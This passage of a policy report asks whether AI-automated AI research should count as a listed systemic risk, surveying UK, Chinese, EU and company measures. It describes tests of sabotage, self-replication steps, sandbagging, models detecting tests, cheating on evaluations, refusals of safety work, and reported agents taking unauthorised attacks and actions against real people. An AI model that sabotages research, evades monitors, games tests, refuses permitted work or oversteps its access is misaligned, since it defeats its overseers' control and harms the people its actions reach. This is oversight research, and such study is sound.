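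This wording resembles the red line that scientists had proposed in Beijing two months earlier, but it is weaker in two ways. First, it refers to "adaptation" rather than to systems improving themselves. Adaptation might mean a model adjusting its code to run on different chips, and it doesn't naturally include designing a better successor. Second, it mentions only human approval, whereas the scientists also required human assistance. A company that authorised its agents to do all its research unaided would have given approval, so that research would fall outside the ministers' example.

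The ministers planned to work with companies to identify the thresholds at which risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described this as the first agreement between countries to develop shared thresholds. The ministers had not decided which capabilities to include, so research automation could have been discussed.

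The Paris summit of February 2025 produced a statement mainly about jobs, sustainability and access to AI, with no such thresholds. China signed it, but Britain and the United States did not. The India summit in New Delhi a year later also concentrated on spreading the benefits of AI. Neither summit made research automation a priority, and governments turned to other subjects just before good measurements of it began to appear.

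### The companies' promises in Seoul

Sixteen companies made more specific promises at the Seoul summit. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer whose chief executive had signed the Beijing statement. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which AGORA holds in its archive of AI policy texts, committed each company to publish a safety framework, set thresholds for intolerable risks, monitor how close its models were to them, and explain what it would do if a model crossed one. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

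Under the commitments, companies choose which risks their frameworks cover, with advice from "trusted actors" such as their home governments where appropriate. A company can therefore omit automated AI research and still keep its commitments, which helps to explain why only half of the 12 frameworks that the International AI Safety Report compared covered it.

The commitments suit the example laboratory better than many laws do, because they apply to developing models as well as deploying them. They also let a company base its thresholds on the context in which it uses a model, while the EU code's tiers depend mainly on what a model can do. If the laboratory had signed, it could have set a threshold at AI leading half of its research. It would then have had to monitor the share as it rose from a quarter and plan its response in advance. But it could also have written a framework that covered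 weapons and hacking and left out automated research. The commitments are voluntary, so in either case the laboratory would face no penalty under them for changing its mind.

### How the AI Security Institute classifies the subject

The British government set up the AI Security Institute in November 2023 to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. The institute has placed research automation under several different headings.

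In its early recruitment, the AI Security Institute treated automated AI research as a loss-of-control risk. A January 2024 job notice, carried by WiredGov, sought someone to lead tests for capabilities that could precede extreme harms from loss of control, with a focus on autonomous replication and "uncontrolled self-improvement". The institute also paid Epoch AI to interview researchers about the automation of AI research. It filed those interviews under "Autonomous Systems" in August 2024.

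The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* (May 2025) lists six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Research automation is not one of them and would fit best under autonomous systems, which covers AI that acts harmfully without meaningful human oversight. The institute planned to study how people could lose control of AI inside the companies that develop it. It also planned to test whether models could hide weaknesses in a developer's code or sabotage alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

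The agenda's section on control deals most directly with automated laboratories. The institute describes developers' own systems as one of the most critical environments for this work, because AI there may have access to sensitive code and infrastructure. To test whether safeguards catch a misbehaving agent, the institute builds replicas of those systems and gives agents a legitimate task along with a hidden one, such as stealing a model or sabotaging safety research.

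The institute was also interested in using AI to do alignment research. It pointed out that an AI doing this research could be "honest but wrong". Even a company whose models never deceive anyone may therefore build its next model on a mistake if people can't check the research.

Under societal resilience, the institute's list of large-scale effects to monitor includes overreliance on AI, disruption of labour markets and unstable interactions between agents, but not faster AI development.

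The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) does mention speed. A chart of "autonomy skills" divides the institute's tests into basic skills, simplified self-replication and simplified AI research and development. The caption calls these three "risk areas" and describes the last as AI "dramatically increasing the rate of AI development". It refers readers to the section on loss of control for more about the tests, but that section covers only self-replication and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

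The institute described the risk as faster progress but measured it by testing models' skill, and it referred readers to a discussion of control. It did publish a measure of pace for hacking, which showed that the length of task models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. A similar measure of how much AI speeds up AI research would have been more useful here than another test score.

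By April 2026, the AI Security Institute was again treating the subject as part of loss of control. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* presents the institute's tests of AI research assistants as part of its work on that risk. It warns that misaligned assistants could make future models less safe in ways that are hard to detect. The institute's index, *Updates on AISI's work*, runs to late October 2026 and contains no title from that year that names research automation. The closest is an October post on technical practices for frontier companies, which the institute filed under organisational news.

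### Tests of self-replication

The institute's most detailed published numbers on loss of control come from RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. A model that can copy itself isn't necessarily good at research, but the two abilities would be more dangerous together. RepliBench also shows how the institute breaks a threat scenario into measurable tasks, an approach it could also apply to research automation.

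RepliBench has 20 evaluations, and the institute used 11 of them to follow progress over time. The tasks include passing the identity checks of a financial service and buying computing power from a cloud provider. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models had passed 60%. The institute also published the best score for each of four steps:

- obtaining a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model: 80%
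- obtaining computing power: 84%
- copying the model onto that computing power: 46%
- staying there: 70%

A model has to complete all these steps to succeed. If one model had all four scores, and success at one step didn't affect the next, it would complete the sequence about 22% of the time (0.80 × 0.84 × 0.46 × 0.70). This is only an illustration, because the scores are averages over simplified tasks and may come from different models. The real world would be harder, since the model would also have to avoid detection. The institute judged that models were unlikely to succeed outside a controlled environment.

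The institute used an automated monitor to look for sandbagging in more than 2,700 records of its earlier tests. It found no model that reasoned openly about underperforming, although a few detected that they were being tested and behaved differently. It acknowledged that models might have been sandbagging in ways the monitor couldn't detect. Such sandbagging could also affect tests of research skills.

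These reassuring results describe the models of 2025, and later findings make them a poor guide to how current models behave. In July 2026, the institute reported cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. Later that year, it disclosed that agents in a routine test had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". Its follow-up in October examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised attack through the software supply chain. None of this was self-replication or sandbagging.

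### Tests of AI research assistants

The sabotage tests are closer to the example laboratory's situation. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), researchers had each model play a research assistant inside a leading AI company and asked it to help with research tasks. An "evaluator agent" looked for misaligned behaviour while the model worked. The researchers compared four versions of the scenarios:

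- safety research, with a threat that the model would be replaced
- safety research without the threat
- ordinary AI research, such as improving a model's mathematics, with the threat
- ordinary AI research in which the evaluator agent was not pushed so hard to find misalignment

The comparisons help explain why a model misbehaves. If it sabotaged the work only under threat of replacement, self-preservation would be a plausible cause. If it did so only in safety research, the cause might be the purpose of that work.

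The study covered four models and found no confirmed sabotage, but two frequently refused to help. A refusal is much easier to notice than sabotage, and a company can give the task to a person instead. Refusals could still matter a great deal in an automated laboratory, because if agents refused safety work but did everything else, research on capabilities would speed up while research on safeguards continued at human speed.

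*Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, by Kirk, Souly and colleagues, extended this work to four of Anthropic's Claude models, including Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. One evaluation gave each model opportunities to sabotage safety research without prompting it to do so. Another placed the model partway through a task in which sabotage had already begun, to see whether it would continue. Laboratories where agents take over one another's work face a similar risk, since a model that would never start sabotage might still continue sabotage that another agent began.

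Tests like these are good evidence about a model's tendencies if the model doesn't recognise them. Models can be surprisingly good at working out where they are. In April 2026, the institute described an agent that had identified the institute by name from inside a supposedly isolated environment, despite countermeasures, and partly reconstructed the history of its research. The tests also don't measure acceleration, even when models don't recognise them.

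### Evidence without duties

The House of Lords Library records that in October 2025 the head of MI5, the UK's domestic security service, included loss of control over AI among potential future threats. He spoke of "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". A question to the government in Parliament that December used the same phrase.

Narayan (2025), the responsible minister, answered the question in *Artificial Intelligence*. He said that the risk "warrants close attention" and that the institute's role was to build an evidence base so that the government could understand it. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* adds that the findings inform policy decisions and the institute's daily dealings with AI companies.

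No British statute on frontier AI requires companies to act on those findings. The institute can study research automation, publish results and advise developers, but it can't require a company to measure how much research its AI leads. It also depends on companies to give it access to versions of their models, which they do in some cases before release, and it often can't retrain a model to draw out its full abilities. The institute warns that it may be underestimating what models can do.

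Voluntary access can still be extensive. In July 2026, the institute reported early lessons from trying to defeat the monitoring systems that AI companies use internally. Few regulators with formal powers have been able to examine anything so close to a company's research. But a company can end voluntary access whenever it wants, and has the strongest reason to do so when the results are bad.

If the example laboratory were in London, it would therefore have no duty to report its research automation. It could invite the institute to test its internal model for research skills and sabotage, or it could decline. The institute would probably treat the case as a loss-of-control risk, and it would first check the laboratory's clean record.

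A safety case sketched in the institute's agenda suggests what a thorough check might involve. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, and this one covers an AI agent that a company uses internally and that might leak sensitive information. The company would have to show that its testers had drawn out the agent's full ability to steal data, that its safeguards worked at least as well in use as in testing, and that it had cautiously estimated the chance of a leak.

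The laboratory would find this harder to show at twice the speed, because it would have to repeat the tests about twice as often to keep the same gap between what it had tested and what it was using. Acceleration would therefore matter in the sketch, but only as a reason to distrust old tests.

### China's national framework

China's cybersecurity standards committee published version 2.0 of its *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2025, with guidance from the country's internet regulator. The framework is official policy guidance, not a law, and has no penalties of its own. It separates risks inherent in the technology from those that arise in its applications, and adds a third group for wider effects on society.

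The committee made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles and included the possibility of AI escaping human control. It didn't give research automation a separate category, although, as MIRI reported, the committee has written about recursive self-improvement elsewhere.

China's binding rules would not fill the gap. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services for the public in mainland China. They exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. If the example laboratory were in Beijing, its internal research model would be exempt. EU law raises a similar difficulty, but the Chinese text is clearer about where the duties stop.

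The laboratory could voluntarily follow the national framework and consider whether its agents might escape control. It would have good evidence that they had not escaped, and the framework's categories would not require it to report that AI leads a quarter of its research or that its progress has doubled in speed.

### The Shanghai framework and its tests

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI published a separate *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025, proposing how developers should manage severe risks. The framework is not state policy, and other Chinese companies have no obligation to adopt it.

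The framework sets two kinds of threshold in areas that include cyber offence, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. A yellow line is an early warning, after which a developer should strengthen its safeguards and restrict how it deploys the model. A red line marks an intolerable risk, at which the developer should suspend development or deployment.

Shanghai AI Laboratory's accompanying evaluation report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), divides the risks more finely. It assesses seven areas, including "uncontrolled autonomous AI R&D", and treats strategic deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems as separate areas. Neither the national framework nor the British institute's research agenda gives research automation its own entry.

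None of the models in the 2025 report crossed the yellow line for uncontrolled AI research, and none crossed a red line in any area. Some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for self-replication or for deception, and most models crossed it for persuasion. By the report's measures, automated research was one of the less pressing dangers in mid-2025. That finding is now too old to be much evidence about current models, which complete far longer research tasks.

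An updated evaluation report from February 2026 kept uncontrolled AI research as one of five areas and concentrated on "mis-evolution", in which an agent becomes less safe as it adds to its own memory and tools. This is worth testing because an agent's behaviour can change considerably in this way while the underlying model stays the same. But mis-evolution is much narrower than research automation, since an agent that writes excellent training code for a successor and never changes its own memory or tools would show none.

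The word "uncontrolled" limits the entry further. In the example laboratory, a person supervises and approves all AI-led work, so the research isn't uncontrolled in any ordinary sense. If the laboratory adopted the Shanghai framework, it would have to test whether its model could cross a yellow line, and it might need stronger safeguards if the model did. But it could double its speed again without approaching either line, as long as people kept control. The separate entry has the advantage of making developers examine research automation directly, but it still mainly concerns control.

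### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China had a new opportunity to discuss the subject in autumn 2026. On 25 September, after a summit between the two presidents, the United States announced a "super intelligence" dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The next exchange was due by November.

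Neither name refers to research automation. The American name comes closer, since many researchers expect automated AI research to be the quickest route to superintelligence. But two governments could discuss superintelligence for years without asking who or what is doing the research. The incident channel would be useful if an agent escaped from a laboratory and attacked a foreign company. It would help little with an acceleration like the example laboratory's, because nothing has gone wrong that either side could report.

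Officials who wanted to put research automation on the agenda could cite a statement from each country. China's standards committee has acknowledged recursive self-improvement, and more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies have asked the US government to support international tools for pacing automated AI development. As a modest first step, each side could describe how it measures the share of AI research that AI performs. Each would learn how closely the other was watching its own laboratories, and neither would have to reveal a company's methods or agree to slow down.

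## Would research automation qualify as a listed risk today?

The EU code's drafters removed research automation from their list of risks in December 2024, when hardly anyone had measured it. Companies and outside researchers have since published figures, so the drafters' tests for listing a risk can now be repeated with better evidence. Research automation passes most of them. The results of the others depend on whether the concern is AI doing the research or the research moving too fast.

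### Sabotage and speed

Clymer and colleagues separated these worries after a two-day workshop with 20 participants, and set a threshold for each.

A company reaches the automation threshold when giving up its agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. By then, agents with unintended goals might plant those goals in other models' training data, falsify the results of safety experiments, or fail to report bad behaviour by models they are supposed to check. They might also use the company's computers for unauthorised research, such as how to evade monitoring.

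The threshold for speed is more extreme. AI agents would have to be able to reach catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with little human help and less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. Capabilities count as catastrophic if they are enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. Clymer and colleagues accept that AI may never cross this threshold. If it does, they expect "adaptation lag", in which safeguards and laws fall behind what models can do. Theft would also become more serious, because a stolen model could keep improving.

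The code's entry on loss of control covers only some of these dangers:

| Danger | Covered by loss of control? |
|---|---|
| Agents sabotage safety research or the training of a successor | Yes |
| Agents carry out unauthorised research on the company's computers | Yes |
| An agent copies itself elsewhere and keeps improving | Yes |
| A rogue employee uses obedient agents for sabotage | Doubtful, since a person is directing them |
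| Thieves use a stolen model to build stronger ones | No |
| Safeguards and laws fall behind obedient models | No |

The code's security measures deal separately with thieves and rogue employees. The code has no such provision for adaptation lag, apart from the forecasts and safety margins that signatories prepare for other risks.

### The essential characteristics

To qualify as systemic, a risk must first be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Research automation meets this test. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude led less than 1% of the company's research in February 2026 and 26% in August. Some of the increase may come from staff getting used to delegating, but a rise that large in six months suggests that the newer models can do work their predecessors couldn't.

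The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, for example through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public safety or society. Nobody has traced a major harm in Europe to automated research, so the argument that it qualifies depends on foreseeable harm. The lack of a past catastrophe doesn't rule it out, because loss of control is on the list without one. Chan and colleagues add that faster progress could displace workers before they can retrain and push governments into hasty, badly designed restrictions.

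An activity can be both risky and beneficial, and the code lists cyber offence even though the same skills help defenders. Faster research might also produce defensive tools first, so it is arguably unclear whether the overall effect would be good or bad. Research automation probably still passes this test on foreseeable harm, though the size of the harm is disputed.

The third requirement, that the impact can spread at scale across the value chain, is the hardest to meet. Sabotage meets it because a flaw that an agent hides in a successor model's training would reach every business that builds on that model. Whether faster research meets it is disputed. Customers receive more capable models sooner, but a regulator could reasonably attribute the risks to each model rather than to the pace of research that produced it.

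### The contributing characteristics

Samwald and colleagues list six further characteristics that inform the decision, without specifying how many a risk needs.

| Characteristic | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Grows with capabilities | Met | Better models can lead more of the research |
| Grows with the model's reach | Fails | A model with no outside users could do all of a company's research |
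| Develops quickly | Met | AI-led work at Anthropic grew from under 1% to 26% in six months |
| Triggers other risks | Met | Faster research can bring forward weapons and hacking skills |
| Hard to reverse | Disputed | A company can stop its agents, but can't recover a stolen model |
| A few actors can cause disproportionate harm | Met | A few companies train the most advanced models |

Clymer and colleagues estimate that most safety practices take over two years to prepare. At the example laboratory's doubled pace, a safeguard that takes two years to build would have to handle what used to be four years of progress.

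A company that automates its AI research may find the change hard to reverse. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who no longer work directly on the code could lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. The company might then have too few people who could take the work back from its AI agents.

### The strength of the feedback loop

Recursive self-improvement would be most dangerous if it could keep accelerating without extra staff or chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls this a self-sustaining acceleration and works out when it would happen.

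Their model follows algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to reach a given level of capability. It uses elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. Efficiency affects the rate of further improvement in two ways:

- Directly, because past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. Call this elasticity *d*.
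- Through AI. More efficient algorithms produce more capable models (elasticity *c*), and more capable models find more improvements (elasticity *r*).

The acceleration sustains itself if *d* + (*c* × *r*) is greater than 1. If the sum is below 1, the growth rate falls as efficiency rises, and progress slows unless developers add people or computing power.

In a hypothetical laboratory where *d* is 0.4, *c* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.8, the total is 0.8 and the acceleration fades. If models then become twice as useful for research, *r* rises to 1.6 and the total to 1.2, so the acceleration sustains itself even if nothing else about the laboratory changes.

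Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the real total is still too low. Each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%, but they estimate the actual gain per point at around 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, a 9% gain per point multiplies productivity by about 2.4, and a 15% gain by about 4.

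Tom Cunningham, the paper's lead author, and his co-authors describe the 9% figure as a rough calculation and note that the gain has been increasing. The figure relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, which are hard to trust. METR reviewed a survey of model use that Anthropic had cited in February and found that it had little value as evidence because of its sample size, its framing and the vagueness of its questions. METR also employs Cunningham and helped fund the work, so METR and the paper aren't independent.

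Several bottlenecks could keep the loop weak. People may still have to choose which ideas are worth testing, and tests use a great deal of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. Some improvements also run out. If software uses a chip at 50% efficiency, further work can at most double its speed. AI might therefore cause a spurt of progress that ends when it has used up the easy gains.

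The paper also distinguishes narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. An acceleration in narrow capabilities might mostly affect tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics. Hacking is plausibly another such task, since it is easy to tell whether a break-in worked. Research automation could therefore advance cyber offence well before it advances biological weapons, which need slow laboratory work.

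The result on cascading risks stays the same, because the code requires only that a risk be able to trigger others, and an acceleration that eventually fades can still do that. The 9% estimate gives reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion has begun, but it doesn't justify ignoring a doubling.

### What a company could measure

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* added three practical criteria, including that a model's developer can meaningfully assess the risk. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics for research automation and rated how feasible each would be.

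| Metric | How a company would collect it | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI's research skills | Run benchmarks, such as replicating published papers | High |
| 2. AI compared with people | Give the same tasks to AI, people and mixed teams | Moderate |
| 3. Strength of oversight | Tell a model to sabotage research in a test environment and count how often monitors catch it | Low to moderate |
| 4. Misalignment | Test models for sabotage, deception and cheating | High |
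| 5. Computing efficiency | Compare the computing needed for the same score a year apart | Moderate to high |
| 6. Staff views | Survey researchers on how they use AI and how much faster it makes them | High |
| 7. AI's part in major decisions | Add questions to the approval process for training runs and releases | Low to moderate |
| 8. Researchers' time | Use software that classifies their activities on screen | Moderate |
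| 9. Missed defects | Sample AI-generated work and record when people find its faults | Low to moderate |
| 10. Subversion incidents | Monitor agents' real work and investigate apparent sabotage | Low to moderate |
| 11. Researcher numbers and performance | Use staff records | Moderate to high |
| 12. Uses of computing power | Label the jobs that run on the company's clusters | Moderate to high |
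| 13. Computing's share of research spending | Use the company's accounts | High |
| 14. Agents' permissions | List what agents may do and who must approve it | Moderate to high |

The metrics are most useful together. If AI takes a larger part in major decisions while more defects get past reviewers, the company has a problem that neither metric would show alone. The example laboratory could use metric 3 to check how far it can trust its clean record.

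Metric 5 measures progress most directly, but it doesn't identify the cause, since better data or larger training runs can raise efficiency without any help from AI. Most of the metrics also lag behind events. Chan and colleagues describe a company that automates almost everything but barely speeds up because one task still needs people. When AI takes over that task, progress could accelerate dramatically even though the metrics hardly change.

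The drafters required only that methods for assessing a risk exist or could reasonably be developed, so the risk from automation meets this requirement. The risk from speed partly meets it. A company can measure its own progress, but adaptation lag also depends on how prepared everyone else is, and these metrics don't cover power companies' defences or the pace of lawmaking. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report some figures to governments in confidence, perhaps combined into industry totals. Officials could then compare the pace of research with their own preparations.

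### What the companies have measured

Another practical criterion was established practice, meaning someone has already shown how to assess aspects of the risk. In January 2026, Toner and colleagues still considered the evidence insufficient for measuring or forecasting research automation, though much more evidence was available by the autumn.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces measures of how much research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. The company examined internal work records such as Slack messages for the R&D Automation Index, which produced the 26% figure. Mint reports that more than 90% of the research involved AI at least as a collaborator.

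In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it was taken and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or at least 21,000 of the more than one billion decisions made that month. The total doesn't show how many of these blocks stopped attempts at subversion rather than ordinary mistakes.

A second system reviewed the agents' work afterwards. It flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 reached a person. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* puts the flagged share at one or two transcripts per thousand. These figures imply that a person saw about one in every one to two million transcripts through this process. That may be enough if the automated reviewers are reliable, but Anthropic is then using AI to oversee AI.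 Staff also review work in other ways, and The Decoder reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at the company. That review protects against errors but slows research, so Anthropic has a commercial reason to reduce it.

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. In November, AP (2026) reported METR's finding that the company was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. These findings can both be true because they use different baselines. Anthropic compared its research with the same work done without AI, while METR compared progress with an earlier period, and extra chips or staff could explain part of the speedup METR found.

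OpenAI claimed in September to have built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to finish. People still direct it and set the priorities. The claim is about what the system can do, so it can't be compared directly with Anthropic's figure for how much work AI leads.

OpenAI and Anthropic both measured their own automation. They have an incentive to exaggerate it to investors, but Chan and colleagues point out that they might understate it to avoid government intervention. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of standard methods and the danger of using AI to evaluate AI's work.

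METR's study is a partial exception, despite Anthropic's redactions. METR could state its main conclusions freely and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. But much of that material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations remained quite uncertain. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. If they can publish what they find, outsiders will have much better grounds for trusting the figures.

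Research automation now meets the criterion of established practice, although the quality of the evidence is a separate problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside companies. If so, only developers can make the assessment without someone else's permission, which is awkward for a regulator but satisfies the drafters' criterion.

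The remaining practical criterion is coverage in major international frameworks. Recognition has grown since 2024. Clymer and colleagues quote a warning about a "rapid pace of change in AI development" from a joint report by the American and British AI safety institutes. The International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus also discuss research automation, but neither gives it its own entry, so it is disputed whether research automation meets this criterion.

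### A capability is not a harm

In December 2024, the drafters adopted the strongest objection to a separate entry for research automation. The AI Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, and a model can be good at research without ever harming anyone. If harm does follow, it will probably come from a cyberattack, a weapon or a loss of control, which already have entries.

One reply is that loss of control isn't a harm either. A model that nobody can shut down causes no harm until it acts, and it would probably need dangerous skills to do much damage. The second draft acknowledged this by including failures of oversight that lead to other systemic risks. The entries on weapons and cyber offence also describe steps towards harm, since they concern models that enable attacks, so limiting the EU's list to harms would remove nearly all of its entries.

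This defeats the strict version of the objection, but it doesn't show that research automation belongs on the list. A developer should always want to end a loss of control, whereas research automation is usually something the developer chose for good reasons, and it may be going well. In the example laboratory, AI leads a quarter of the research, and that doesn't have to mean anything is wrong. Research automation is more like a condition that can make loss of control more likely or worse.

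The reply works much better for adaptation lag. If a model can help someone design a pathogen and nobody has built the safeguards, the situation is already dangerous in the same sense as loss of control, even if the model is obedient and no attack has happened. Adaptation lag leads to harm through other listed risks, but so does loss of control, and the drafters accepted the overlap in that case.

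An entry for adaptation lag would still be harder to apply. A developer can find out whether a model resisted shutdown, but judging whether progress is "too fast" requires knowing what safeguards exist and how long the missing ones will take. The first draft's entry named something easy to recognise but not dangerous in itself. The best candidate for a listed risk today is therefore progress that outruns safeguards, with research automation as its main source.

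### How the list could change

The European Commission is next due to consider updating the code by about mid-2027. The second draft made the AI Office responsible for reviewing the code regularly and listed emerging systemic risks as one reason to update it. Signing is voluntary, so a company that objected to adding a risk to the list could presumably decline to sign the revised version.

The AI Office could act sooner through its guidelines. In the code's second draft, the drafters noted that parts of the risk list might belong in guidelines because the definition of systemic risk applies to every provider, not just signatories. Guidelines could influence how companies such as Meta, which refused to sign, interpret their duties under the Act. Signatories have agreed to read the code in accordance with the Office's guidance on the Act. If that guidance explained when accelerating research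 amounts to a systemic risk, signatories would have to take the explanation into account even without a new code.

Under Measure 2.1, signatories also consider information from outside initiatives that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose. Samwald and colleagues give the International Network of AI Safety Institutes as an example, so a warning from the network about the pace of research could count in the same way as one from the AI Office. In the longer term, the EU intends harmonised standards to replace the code, and their list of risks could be different.

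Researchers' proposals mostly concern the information a new entry would need. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how quickly their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They found no public data on how much companies spend running AI for their own research. Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers promptly tell their home governments about any catastrophic risk that emerges from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models used only internally. Under that proposal alone, an American laboratory would warn the US government, and the AI Office might have to wait for that government to pass the warning on.
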